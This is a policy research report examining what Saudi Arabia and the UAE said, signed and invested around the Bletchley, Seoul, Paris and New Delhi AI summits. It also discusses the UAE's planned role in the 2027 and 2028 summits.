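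The complaint about national security has some merit, since a footnote limits the Paris statement to civil uses of AI and the text contains nothing on weapons or hostile states. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the British government disagreed with. A year later Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, which comes closest to mentioning national security in the phrase "potential security aspects". If the problem at Paris was a lack of substance on security, it's hard to see why New Delhi was acceptable. The government's priorities may have changed, or the American signature may have made the second decision easier, but the government's public statement on Paris isn't enough to establish the reason.

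The United States gave no official reasons for refusing to sign, the Law Gazette reported. The only evidence of its motives is CSIS's report of irritation at multilateralism and inclusivity, and a speech in which Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, had expected the refusal. After reading the January draft, he told Transformer that signing it wouldn't be in the new administration's interests and that Britain should "strongly consider also declining".

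By then the draft had almost no language on frontier risks left, so the American refusal is poor evidence of how the United States would have reacted to a sentence on biological weapons.

The New Delhi text fits American preferences closely. It never uses the word "inclusive" or "inclusivity", although one of the summit's working groups was about inclusion, and every platform and set of principles in it is either voluntary or only a reference work. At the summit, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any international mandate to govern AI. Brookings (2026) interpreted the American signature as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, was harsher, telling AFP that an agenda the United States could endorse so readily was "AI-industry approved". Neither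 Brookings nor Kak had evidence that American negotiators had removed the word "safety", though that would be a reasonable guess.

### Who wanted stronger wording, and who wanted weaker

The roles of only a few governments or officials are clearly documented. Britain wrote the first draft at Bletchley and pushed for the phrase "catastrophic harm". The European Commission took a similar position in 2023. Documents seen by Milligan and Deutsch show that it pressed for an international process on frontier AI safety. It wanted the process to address cyberattacks and advanced systems escaping control, partly so that the result would match the EU's own AI law.

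In their Seoul statement, the ministers thank South Korea and Britain as co-chairs but do not indicate which government proposed the thresholds or the two examples of severe risk.

France, which hosted the Paris summit, was sceptical of catastrophic risks. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had called them "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them, according to Transformer. India seems to have been relaxed about safety rather than hostile to it. Singh and colleagues say it stayed committed to safety discussions through the proposed Commons while "not pushing for" safety in the declaration.

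Saudi Arabia and the UAE do not appear in any of these accounts. A narrow search in English found no reports of a Saudi or Emirati amendment, objection or reservation at any of the four summits. Nobody has yet checked the Arabic press for such reports, which would be at least as likely to appear there.

Even a thorough search might not find evidence that a Gulf state asked for softer wording. In the three best-documented cases of softening ("dangerous" at Bletchley, the monitoring promise at Paris and the Safety Commons in New Delhi), journalists or analysts knew the earlier wording, but their accounts don't identify the government that asked for the change. The public record would probably look the same if a Saudi or Emirati negotiator had been behind one of these changes.

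No public explanation for Saudi Arabia's missing signature has turned up, which is some evidence that it did not refuse on principle. A government that objected to a text because it mentioned loss of control could have been expected to say so publicly, as Britain did about its own complaints at Paris. Saudi Arabia had the opportunity there, since the president of SDAIA was part of its delegation to the opening, according to the Saudi foreign ministry.

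A small piece of evidence suggests that Riyadh did not oppose the safety passages. Two days after the Seoul summit, Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins global leaders at Seoul summit to advance AI safety* (2024) reported the kingdom's part in the joint statement to readers at home and gave prominence to cooperation on safety tests. If Riyadh had fought the safety passages and lost, a Saudi newspaper would have been more likely to lead with innovation. But newspapers tend to present whatever their government has signed as a success, so the article is equally consistent with Riyadh having argued for the wording or merely accepted it.

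## What the Saudi and Emirati delegations said at Bletchley Park and Seoul

Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, the president of SDAIA, led the Saudi delegation at both summits. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, represented his country at Bletchley Park, but it is unclear who did so in Seoul. Both men spoke publicly about AI's risks. Al Olama gave the starkest warnings, in the UAE before the first summit.

### Al-Ghamdi at Bletchley Park

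On the first day, participants split up for four roundtables on types of risk, then for four more on what different groups should do about them. According to Leaders MENA's *Saudi Arabian Official Participates in UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023), Al-Ghamdi joined a roundtable on unpredictable leaps in what frontier AI can do, then one on what scientists should do about the risks. Misuse and loss of control had their own roundtables, apparently at the same time as his first, so his absence from those doesn't show a lack of interest.

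The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the chairs' summaries of the roundtables. Al-Ghamdi's first roundtable warned that a developer can't take back an openly released model if it turns out to have dangerous capabilities. His second called for "non-removable off switches". The summaries name only the chairs, so they don't show whether he agreed, objected or said nothing.

His own speech is better documented. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia affirms commitment to AI for humanity* (2023) reported that he stressed the need for "a shared understanding of the risks associated with frontier AI". This is very close to the first of the UK Government's five published objectives for the summit, a "shared understanding of the risks posed by frontier AI" and of the need to act on them. In the newspaper's account, he called for collaboration but didn't mention weapons, cyberattacks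 or AI systems escaping control.

Most of Al-Ghamdi's speech was about the benefits of AI. He said it could change the whole approach to learning, and described Saudi work on detecting breast cancer and a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that was up to 92% accurate. He also promoted a scheme with Google Cloud to train 25,000 women in AI skills.

Al-Ghamdi was addressing a topic the British hosts had asked ministers to discuss, as they had set aside one of the second-day sessions for AI's opportunities. The chairs' summary of that session, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), also mentions cancer diagnosis and education.

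His meetings on the sidelines reveal a little more, because he had more say over their subjects. According to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia is one of 28 countries to sign Bletchley Declaration* (2023), which drew on the state news agency SPA, he discussed AI ethics with UNESCO and "international controls" with the Dutch digital minister. He and Josephine Teo of Singapore talked about cooperating on technology as part of Vision 2030, the Saudi plan to diversify the economy. Teo had chaired the roundtable on loss of control the day before, but it is unclear from the article whether they discussed it.

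Saudi Gazette's *SDAIA president engages with global digital leaders at UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023) credited SDAIA with advocating "a standardized international approach to ethical AI governance". Ethics was also the theme of a roundtable that British and Saudi officials held a month earlier, in the run-up to the summit. They discussed privacy, public trust and transparency, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia-UK roundtable on AI tackles ethics, regulations*.

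### Al Olama before and after Bletchley

Al Olama spoke at Bletchley on the first day. The evidence is a Reuters photograph that the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, later published with a caption. No text of the speech has turned up. *Bletchley Declaration targets 'harms' in a new age of AI*, Duncan's article in The National, reported that the UAE had endorsed proposals on "potential catastrophic harms", but quoted no Emirati official.

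His views are much easier to find outside the summit. In May 2023 he called for a global coalition to police AI and compared the oversight AI needed to nuclear monitoring. When a country enriches uranium to weapons grade, he said, "whether they disclose or not, the world knows", as Warner reported in *UAE calls for global coalition to police artificial intelligence* (2023). On 11 October, three weeks before Bletchley, he told an audience in Dubai that a "big catastrophe" loomed if regulation took too long, according to The National's *Big catastrophe looms if it takes too long to regulate AI* (2023).

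In Abu Dhabi four weeks after Bletchley, the UAE's AI minister compared governments that overregulate AI to the calligraphers who kept the printing press out of the Middle East for nearly 200 years, as Hetzner reported in *World’s first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (2023). In a December podcast from Fortune (2023), he said governments must use AI "responsibly for current generations, responsibly for future generations". At Davos in January 2024, he listed AI with climate change and pandemics as the big challenges facing humanity and said officials needed to understand the technology before regulating it, according to GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*.

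The October and November warnings are compatible, because someone can want inspectors for the most dangerous AI systems and very few rules for a hospital's scheduling software.

The uranium comparison is harder to reconcile with what he said in the Dubai Future Foundation's *Forward-thinking governments are best positioned to lead the development of AI applications*: "You cannot govern AI". He proposed governing its "use cases" instead. Nuclear inspectors check how far a country has enriched its uranium, whatever its stated purpose. The risk thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul similarly depend on what a model can do rather than its intended use. If a government regulated only use cases, its rules would not cover a dangerous model until someone used it. It is unclear which remark came first, so they can't show that he changed his mind.

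Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, visited Abu Dhabi in February 2024 and saw "a great deal of synergy" between the two countries' approaches to safe innovation, according to The National's *UK seeks to take UAE AI collaboration to the next level* (2024). Her remark was to be expected, because she was there to ask for closer cooperation.

### Whether a Saudi delegate attended in Seoul

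Saudi Arabia agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but that doesn't prove that any Saudi representative was in the room. The UK government's list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), names only 20 governments. Eight of the 27 countries that agreed to the statement are missing, including Chile, Kenya and the Netherlands.

The British list includes Saudi Arabia. *The Government Will Step Up to Ensure AI Safety and Sustainability*, a Korean news report in Asia Business Daily, reported that 19 countries attended the ministers' session, and its list includes the UAE but not Saudi Arabia.

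The Korean list is incomplete, however. It has 17 names, including the EU, rather than 19. Besides Saudi Arabia, it omits France, Italy and the United States, which are all on the British list. Asia Business Daily's next report, *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*, counted 21 delegations and included the Americans and the French.

Two other sources show that Saudi Arabia did attend, and sent its most senior AI official, Al-Ghamdi. *South Korea AI Summit* (2024), a gallery from the Bulgarian news agency BTA, includes an Associated Press photograph taken just before the ministers' session on 22 May. Its caption places Al-Ghamdi at the left of the front row, beside Donelan. South Korea's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, and Transport explained in *Discussed cooperation plans with the Saudi Minister of Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that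 he had come to the country for that session and had asked for a separate meeting about smart cities.

The UAE is on both lists, but neither names its delegate, and no Emirati statement from the ministers' session has turned up. The British list also includes two Abu Dhabi organisations, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body that also attended Bletchley. Emirati developers joined the companies' safety pledge at the summit, according to The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024). Neither summit's list includes any Saudi companies or institutes.

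### What Al-Ghamdi said in Seoul

The fullest account of Al-Ghamdi's speech to the ministers is an English paraphrase from the news site Bawaba AI, so its exact wording is not a reliable guide to his. He spoke of "safety challenges related to General Purpose AI", the broad category of models that includes frontier AI, and called for safety assessments and strict protocols. He said Saudi Arabia would help write international safety standards and base policies and public-awareness campaigns on the international scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley.

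This came closer to discussing severe risk than anything in the reports of his Bletchley speech, but he still named no particular disaster and referred only to "negative impacts" and "negative effects". Again, he was following the programme. According to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the first part of the ministers' session was about AI safety, and participants were supposed to draw on the interim scientific report.

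Al-Ghamdi took a different tone at a roundtable on open-source AI, which outside developers can use and adapt. He praised it for making "advanced tools and algorithms accessible to a broad spectrum of creators", according to Arab News' *SDAIA chief calls for strong legal frameworks to mitigate AI risks* (2024). The specific dangers he discussed were to privacy and data security, and he called for globally consistent data protection laws to address them.

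Six months earlier he had sat in the Bletchley roundtable that warned about dangerous open models. It had also acknowledged the benefits of openness, so he wasn't contradicting it. But if the minister had been very worried about misuse of frontier AI, he would probably have raised it here, where it was most relevant.

Saudi Gazette described the statement that the Saudi government had agreed to in Seoul in milder terms than the ministers had used. The ministers wrote about "severe" risks, including chemical and biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. Saudi Gazette left out both examples and reported that the statement recognised "significant risks".

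The table sorts the two men's statements from this period by subject.

| Speaker and occasion | Severe or loss-of-control risk | Ethics and responsible use | Access and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Olama, May 2023 | Oversight like that of uranium enrichment | | |
| Al Olama, October 2023 | "Big catastrophe" if regulation is slow | | |
| Al-Ghamdi, Bletchley | Risks of frontier AI, with no harm named | | Health care, education, skills for women |
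| Al Olama, November 2023 | | | Danger of overregulation |
| Al Olama, December 2023 | | Duties to present and future generations | |
| Al Olama, January 2024 | AI ranked with pandemics and climate change | | |
| Al-Ghamdi, Seoul ministers' session | Safety of general-purpose AI, with no harm named | Ethical standards, public awareness | Economic diversification |
| Al-Ghamdi, Seoul roundtable | | Privacy and data protection | Open-source AI |

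The first column has more entries than a sceptic might expect, but all of them are general. Al Olama spoke of catastrophe but gave none of the summit texts' examples, while Al-Ghamdi used the summits' vocabulary and did not mention catastrophe.

### The meetings for ten countries

On the second day at Bletchley, leaders from ten countries and the EU met ten AI developers to discuss safety testing. The same ten countries later issued the Seoul Declaration. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were among the 18 Bletchley countries left out of the meeting, as were China, India and Brazil. Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain were also left out, but the EU represented them.

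The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out what the group agreed. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders test the frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to exchange staff, develop shared testing methods and eventually write shared standards. They would also share results, when it was safe, with other countries where people would use the models.

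For example, if British testers found that a new chatbot could help someone design a pathogen, they might warn Saudi officials before the chatbot went on sale in Saudi Arabia. But those officials would have had no part in choosing the test or deciding what counted as failing it.

A week later, ministers did not clearly distinguish between the two groups. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government credited "an unprecedented range of attendees" with a set of measures that began with the testing agreement. A reader could easily think that all 28 countries had agreed to it. The UK Government's chair's summary is more precise and attributes the agreement to "a number of countries".

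The Seoul leaders' session was a 90-minute video conference on the evening of 21 May 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. The programme called for "a limited number of participants" to report on how they were keeping their Bletchley commitments. Saudi Arabia and the UAE had also made those commitments but were not among the participants due to report.

The leaders' Statement of Intent explicitly followed on from the Bletchley testing session. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* describes the statement as one of the summit's main achievements because it committed the signatories' AI safety institutes to work together as a network.

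The two Gulf states lost very little influence over the wording of the summit texts by being left out of some sessions. All 28 countries had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration the day before the testing session. In Seoul, the most detailed language on severe risk was in the ministers' statement, and both states attended the ministers' session.

The bigger loss was influence over testing. Under the ministers' statement, a model may be too dangerous if it can meaningfully help someone make a chemical weapon, but someone still has to decide how to measure "meaningfully". If the institutes in the network do this, the ten governments behind them will largely determine what the thresholds mean in practice.

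The exclusion doesn't seem to have been a judgement on Gulf views about risk. The testing group wanted to work with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", and most of the ten were already close allies. It also promised to cooperate with more countries.

All the countries at Bletchley could take part in one piece of technical work, the scientific report, through representatives on its advisory panel. Al-Ghamdi told ministers in Seoul that Saudi Arabia was actively helping to prepare the report.

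### Agreement or courtesy

Al-Ghamdi kept to the topics on the programme at both summits, so he would probably have given much the same speeches whether he was sincere or merely polite. His remarks on frontier AI are therefore weak evidence that Saudi Arabia was concerned about its risks, and his remarks on eye screening are equally weak evidence that it was indifferent to them.

Politeness to a British host can't explain what Al Olama said in May 2023, because he was speaking at a newspaper's forum more than five months before Bletchley. The monitoring he proposed was also more intrusive than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. He may have had other motives as well, since a small country has a lot to gain from a system that reveals what larger ones are building, but that doesn't make his concern insincere.

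It also doesn't show that the UAE pushed for the declaration's warnings. Al Olama was calling for oversight in general, and no evidence connects his remarks to the drafting. By the test set out earlier, "accepted" still describes both governments at both summits, though the UAE's minister had clearly thought about catastrophe before he was given a text about it.

Saudi Arabia's work on the scientific report is the best evidence of its agreement so far, because this work takes effort and continues after the speeches. SDAIA took part for a second consecutive year in the 2026 edition, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026*. It would help to know what the Saudi representatives contributed. If they asked for a stronger chapter on loss of control, that would be strong evidence of agreement, but joining the panel without commenting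 would suggest courtesy.

The most useful documents would be the two governments' replies to the British draft of 16 October 2023, which still included a passage on AI systems that seek influence for themselves. A Saudi or Emirati request to keep that passage would be strong evidence of agreement, and a request to delete it would be evidence of resistance. British or Korean notes of the closed roundtables could also help if they record who said what.

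Another test is whether the delegations used the same language under a different host. In Paris in 2025, Al-Ghamdi presented Saudi Arabia as a model of AI governance, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads AI governance on global stage* (2025). If he left out severe risk there, that would slightly support the view that the earlier language was a courtesy to the hosts. It would be weak evidence because the French organisers were sceptical about catastrophe, so a polite guest who did worry about it might have kept that to himself.

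## Speeches, deals and hosting plans at Paris and New Delhi

Al-Ghamdi did not mention severe risk in his Paris speech, and the available reports from Paris and New Delhi don't show any other Gulf delegate mentioning it. The UAE agreed to a very large investment in France four days before the Paris summit opened, and in New Delhi it gained a role in running the next two summits. Saudi Arabia sent its foreign minister to Paris but didn't sign the statement, and it has not publicly explained why.

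### Who went to Paris

Prince Faisal bin Farhan, the Saudi foreign minister, led the Saudi delegation at the opening on behalf of Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, according to the Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *On behalf of His Royal Highness the Crown Prince* (2025). Al-Ghamdi and the Saudi ambassador to France accompanied him.

Kuwait and Qatar sent ministers too. Omar Al-Omar, Kuwait's communications minister, represented the country's emir. Zawya's *Kuwait, Qatar discuss ways to bolster telecommunications cooperation* reported that he met his Qatari counterpart, Mohammad Al-Mannai, on the sidelines. No report of a Bahraini or Omani delegation has been found.

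Who represented the UAE is less clear. Its president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, was in Paris on 6 February to see President Emmanuel Macron, but reports of that visit don't show who stayed for the summit or came later. The state news agency's story on the final statement, published in Aletihad, includes remarks from Macron and a British spokesman but none from an Emirati.

| | Most senior known representative at Paris | Risks named in reported remarks | Signed the statement |
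|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | None known | | No |
| Kuwait | Communications minister | None in particular | No |
| Oman | None known | | No |
| Qatar | Communications minister | None | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Foreign minister | Inequality and bias | No |
| UAE | Unclear | None | Yes |

Al-Ghamdi spoke on 10 February at a session that Macron and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, attended. According to Arab News, he warned that AI could worsen inequality, reinforce bias and favour certain groups if too narrow a range of people made the policies.

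He spent much of the speech listing Saudi achievements. He said the kingdom had published 65 AI policies on an OECD database, which put it third after the United States and Britain. It had also launched an Arabic-language observatory for AI policies and incidents, a charter on AI ethics for the Islamic world, and a research centre on AI ethics affiliated with UNESCO. He offered Saudi help in shaping the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group.

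Neither Arab News nor Leaders MENA's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) reports him mentioning the kingdom's part in the International AI Safety Report, which had just come out, although both cover his list in some detail. The summit was a good time to bring it up, so the omission may suggest that Riyadh was not proud of its work on severe risk. But both articles draw on the Saudi state news agency, so they count as one source, and the agency may have cut a mention of the report.

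His omission slightly strengthens the case that he had borrowed his earlier language about frontier AI from the hosts, but it was not unusual. CSIS found that leaders in Paris substantially played down AI safety in their speeches.

Most of the Kuwaiti officials kept to generalities about innovation and ethics, and one wanted the country to stay ahead in the race to adopt AI. The exception was Sheikh Fahad Nayef Al-Sabah of the communications ministry, who called for a unified regulatory framework, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait delegation praises successful participation in Paris's 'Working for AI' summit* (2025). His call went further than anything in the Paris statement, so Kuwait's missing signature probably doesn't reflect a dislike of international rules.

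### The Emirati campus in France

The UAE did its main business in Paris before the summit. On 6 February, Sheikh Mohamed and Macron watched officials sign a framework agreement on AI at the Élysée Palace. The agreement centred on a 1-gigawatt AI campus in France, the same capacity as the Stargate UAE cluster in Abu Dhabi.

Khaldoon Al Mubarak signed for the UAE, and the French foreign and economy ministers signed for France. Al Mubarak is a member of Abu Dhabi's council on AI and advanced technology and runs Mubadala, one of the emirate's state investment funds. The published list of the president's delegation includes the industry minister, an adviser on advanced technology and the secretary-general of the Supreme Council for National Security, but not Al Olama, the AI minister.

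Besides the campus, the plan included investment in French and Emirati AI, purchases of advanced chips, and training, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE, French Presidents discuss bilateral ties in Paris* (2025). The two countries also intended to set up "Virtual Data Embassies". With a data embassy, a country usually stores data on servers abroad but keeps it under its own law.

The Emirati account gives no figure for the investment in the campus. Venanzi (2025), in *AI and the UAE's National Strategy 2031*, put it at $30 billion to $50 billion. Other accounts give the same range in euros, which were then worth only a few per cent more than dollars. The euro range would be 28% to 46% of the €109 billion in AI investment that France announced around the summit.

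It is unclear how much of this the UAE itself would pay. AFP's headline in Jusoor Post's *UAE to invest billions in France AI data centre* (2025) presents the money as Emirati. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *UAE* (2025) describes investments by a consortium of French and Emirati "champions", so French companies would presumably provide some of the money.

The framework set a target but did not order any construction. In May 2025 the Emirati fund MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, the French AI company Mistral and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a joint venture to build a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris. They planned to start construction in the second half of 2026 and begin operations by 2028. Even on that schedule, the campus would be in the early stages of construction in December 2026.

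The Emirati account mentions "responsible use" of AI once but doesn't mention testing models or limiting what customers may train on the campus. These omissions aren't very surprising in an agreement about land, power and chips, but they mean that the largest Gulf commitment connected with any of the four summits had no visible safety component.

### Why Saudi Arabia did not sign at Paris

Saudi Arabia may have objected to the wording, followed the United States, run out of time or not cared enough.

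The AI Action Summit statement refers to human rights law, gender equality and the effects of AI on energy use, which a Saudi official might have disliked. The safety paragraph is much less likely to have been the objection, because it names no severe risk and Saudi Arabia had accepted far stronger language in Seoul.

But Saudi Arabia had already agreed to a reference to human rights in the Bletchley Declaration, and a year after Paris it endorsed a New Delhi text with a section on energy efficiency. The UAE, also a monarchy and an oil exporter, signed the Paris statement. Al-Ghamdi used some of the statement's main terms in his own speech, calling for a "trustworthy, and inclusive AI ecosystem". He also expressed concern about inequality, another theme of the statement.

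A conversation two days after the summit is further evidence that France and Saudi Arabia did not quarrel over the wording. On 13 February Prince Faisal spoke with Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, and both "hailed the prospects" that the summit had created, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *Saudi Arabia* (2025). They wanted to cooperate on "trustworthy, safe and secure AI". French officials wrote this account and would probably have left out a complaint. Still, they put AI first, before Gaza, Lebanon and Syria, which would be odd if the two governments had just quarrelled over the summit's main text.

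The theory that Riyadh followed Washington is more plausible. Saudi Arabia wanted American chips, and the two governments later reached a large AI agreement. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the Saudi and Emirati deals as a way to tie Gulf infrastructure to American rather than Chinese technology. The countries that missed only the Paris text (Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Britain) also all have close security ties with the United States.

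But so do Japan, South Korea and Australia, and they all signed. The UAE fits this theory least well, because it wanted American chips at least as badly and also signed. It has since continued to support the kind of multilateral work that Washington dislikes. In Geneva in July 2026, Al Olama told the UN secretary-general that the UAE supported the UN's efforts to build a global framework for cooperation on AI, Aletihad reported. A Gulf government can evidently depend on American technology without copying American positions on AI diplomacy. Al-Ghamdi's speech also praised inclusive governance, which was an odd choice if he meant to show solidarity with the United States.

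Late clearance is plausible because the timetable was tight. A sentence of the statement changed after 7 February, three days before the summit. The EU's member governments had already discussed several drafts, but they still had to extend their vote twice. It opened on 5 February and closed at 7.09 the next evening, according to the Council of the EU. A government without such a procedure might have been quicker, or might still have been waiting for approval when the list came out.

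However, the Saudi foreign minister was in Paris on the crown prince's behalf, and probably few people were better placed to get a quick answer. Business Recorder also reported that the list of signatories stayed open after the event. Lateness can explain why Saudi Arabia was missing on 11 February, but not why it seems never to have joined later, the way New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration.

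That leaves the possibility that Riyadh attached little importance to the statement. It could still have sent a senior delegation because it cared about the summit itself. Prince Faisal also had other reasons to keep up good relations with Macron, including a conference on a two-state solution for Israel and the Palestinians that France and Saudi Arabia were about to co-chair.

Kuwait and Qatar both sent ministers who spoke warmly about cooperation but did not sign. None of the Gulf governments known to have sent a minister to the summit itself signed. The UAE's signature may therefore be the decision that needs a special explanation. Unlike its neighbours, the UAE had just agreed on a huge joint project with the host, which gave it a reason to sign.

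Low priority, perhaps combined with slow paperwork, fits the evidence best, but it would fit almost any evidence, because indifference to a text leaves few traces. No document shows which explanation is correct, so the evidence supports saying that Saudi Arabia "stayed out" of the Paris statement, but not that it "resisted" it. The kingdom's reply to the French draft, if it sent one, would probably settle the question.

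### Who went to New Delhi

Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi and the president's son, led the Emirati delegation to the AI Impact Summit. This time Al Olama was on the published list. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *On behalf of the UAE President, Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi arrives* lists the visit's aims as sustainable development, partnerships with leading technology companies and a more competitive economy.

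Sheikh Khaled attended the opening session and met Macron. Virgin Radio Dubai's *H.H. Sheikh Khaled holds talks with Macron at India's AI Summit* reported that the two discussed research, using advanced technologies and speeding up digital transformation. It also says the summit discussions covered public-private partnerships and support for emerging economies. It doesn't quote Sheikh Khaled on any risks.

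Al-Ghamdi was again due to represent Saudi Arabia, on 19 and 20 February. He planned to present Vision 2030 projects that use technology for humanitarian and economic purposes, according to News On AIR's *SDAIA President Dr. Abdullah Alghamdi to represent Saudi Arabia* (2026), a report from India's public broadcaster. The report also mentions "responsible" AI and closer ties with India. Because it was published before the trip, it is evidence of what Riyadh wanted to display, but a poor guide to anything Al-Ghamdi said in closed meetings or in answer to questions.

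Attendance by the smaller delegations is less clear. Oman is listed on the declaration, but a government can agree to the text without sending anyone to the summit. Qatar isn't listed, but that doesn't show it stayed away, since its minister had been in Paris the year before and Qatar hadn't signed there either.

The summit brought in about $250 billion in investment pledges for AI infrastructure in India and another $20 billion for deep-tech companies, which work on advanced science and engineering, according to the business newsletter EnterpriseAM. The newsletter doesn't say how much came from the Gulf. It describes the pledges as an opening for energy companies and infrastructure funds from its own region, which seems to refer to possible Gulf investment rather than money already promised.

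In his reported remarks in New Delhi, Al Olama discussed the UAE's coming role in the summits and said that the future of AI depended on dialogue between governments and institutions with different perspectives. Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026), which reproduces the state news agency's text, contains nothing like his 2023 warning of a "big catastrophe". It includes a call for AI that is "safe, inclusive, and people-centered". "Safe" could mean protected from a catastrophe, but nothing in the article suggests that meaning.

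### Did the investments displace safety?

The harsher view is that the Gulf delegations had come to care about data centres and had stopped caring about severe risk. The UAE's conduct supports this view most. For its best-documented visit to Paris, it sent people who decide on investment and national security and apparently left out its AI minister. On the day they signed the campus agreement, experts were gathering elsewhere in the city for two days of debate on the threats from AI, according to a photo caption in Jusoor Post.

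The UAE also had unusual leverage. Negotiators must have worked on the campus before 6 February, and France was revising the summit statement in January. If the Emirati government had wanted the statement to mention the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul, it could have asked a host that was hoping for tens of billions. There is no sign that it did, though a private request that France turned down would also have left no sign.

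The more charitable view is that Gulf delegates followed the agendas France and India had set. CSIS says Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity, and links the size of the Paris summit to France's goal of attracting investment. French ministers signed the campus agreement as eagerly as the Emiratis did. Many of the companies that had made safety commitments in Seoul had kept them by the time of the Paris summit, but none presented its safety framework there. They talked about innovation and new products instead. India made access and development the themes of the New Delhi summit.

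The hosts' agendas explain more of what the Gulf delegations did than investment does. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait are not known to have made deals at Paris on the scale of the Emirati campus, but their representatives also left out severe risk, so such deals weren't necessary for the omission. Al-Ghamdi had also followed the host's programme at Bletchley Park and Seoul, where it was about safety.

This argument is weaker for the UAE. Its minister had warned of catastrophe in 2023 without a host prompting him, so talk of investment could have replaced a concern he had raised himself. But he gave those warnings at events in the UAE, so the change may only reflect the difference between a panel at home and a diplomatic announcement abroad.

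The UAE also did more than follow France's agenda. France built its summit around attracting large investors, and the UAE was one of the largest. Because France wanted investment and the UAE wanted somewhere to invest, neither had much reason to bring up catastrophic risks, and they didn't need to agree to avoid the subject.

### Geneva in 2027 and the UAE in 2028

According to Dubai Eye's *UAE to host AI Impact Summit in 2028*, Swiss president Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Switzerland would host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and that the UAE would host in 2028.

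The claim that the UAE will co-chair the Geneva summit is a little less secure. It comes from an Emirati state news agency report carried by Sharjah 24, and Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026) repeats it. Dubai Eye reports only that Parmelin expressed interest in working with the UAE before the summit. The announcement by digitalswitzerland, an umbrella organisation for digital policy and business in Switzerland, doesn't mention the UAE, but it was about Swiss opportunities, so the omission isn't strong evidence that the Swiss see the arrangement differently.

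These summits have no rulebook, so the host's powers have to be inferred from earlier ones. At Bletchley Park, Britain decided which governments to invite, chose the subjects of the roundtables and wrote the first draft of the declaration. France chose the five topics for Paris. India held back the New Delhi declaration for a day to collect more signatures. Other governments can reject a sentence in the host's draft, but they have to argue for removing it, which is usually harder than not proposing it.

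A co-chair seems to have less control over a summit than the host. India co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting its own, and the UAE now expects to follow the same path. CSIS credits the French with the change of emphasis in Paris, and India appears in the statement mainly as co-chair and as one of nine founding members of the platform for public-interest AI. If Geneva works the same way, the UAE will see drafts early and can comment on them, but Swiss officials will do most of the writing.

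Neither country has said that it wants severe risk on the agenda. The Emirati announcement covers innovation policy, global standards, safe use and "alignment with human values and ethical principles". The last phrase probably refers to ethics in general rather than the technical problem of alignment. The UAE also promises to transfer knowledge and build skills in developing countries, which continues the themes of New Delhi. When Sheikh Khaled met Parmelin there, they discussed global governance frameworks that would take a "balanced approach" and speed up innovation.

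digitalswitzerland wants to present Switzerland as a home for trustworthy AI and for investment in it. It is coordinating a national action plan on the responsible adoption of AI, which it expects to be the central Swiss contribution to the summit. Businesses, scientists and public bodies are developing the plan for Switzerland's own economy. The Swiss government could still propose something quite different to other governments.

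The plan's timetable included a Digital Summit in May 2026 and a forum in September as major preparatory events for Geneva. Those dates have passed, but events about a Swiss action plan may not have revealed much about the international text. The EU's files are again probably the best place to look for an early draft, though one may not appear there until a few weeks before the summit.

The 2028 summit matters more than the 2027 one for understanding what Gulf governments want. At all four summits so far, Gulf states responded to texts that others had drafted, and most of their responses are not public. As host in 2028, the UAE would normally write the first draft and could invite all six Gulf states. If that draft named biological weapons or loss of control, it would be accurate for the first time to say that the UAE had pushed for a position. If the draft left them out, the UAE could no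 longer attribute the omission to another host.

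## What Gulf governments and developers did after signing

The Emirati company G42 kept its main promise from Seoul by publishing a safety framework four days before the Paris summit. A review of 12 such frameworks ranked it third, although the reviewers' organisation had helped G42 write it. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the other Emirati signatory, missed the deadline and still had no framework at the time of that review. No Saudi developer made the promise. It is harder to see how the governments followed through, and the best evidence is Saudi Arabia's work on the International AI Safety Report.

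### What a developer promised at Seoul

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the day before ministers agreed on their own statement. The signatories are companies and research bodies, not governments. The text has eight numbered promises, as the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows. Put more simply, a signatory undertook to:

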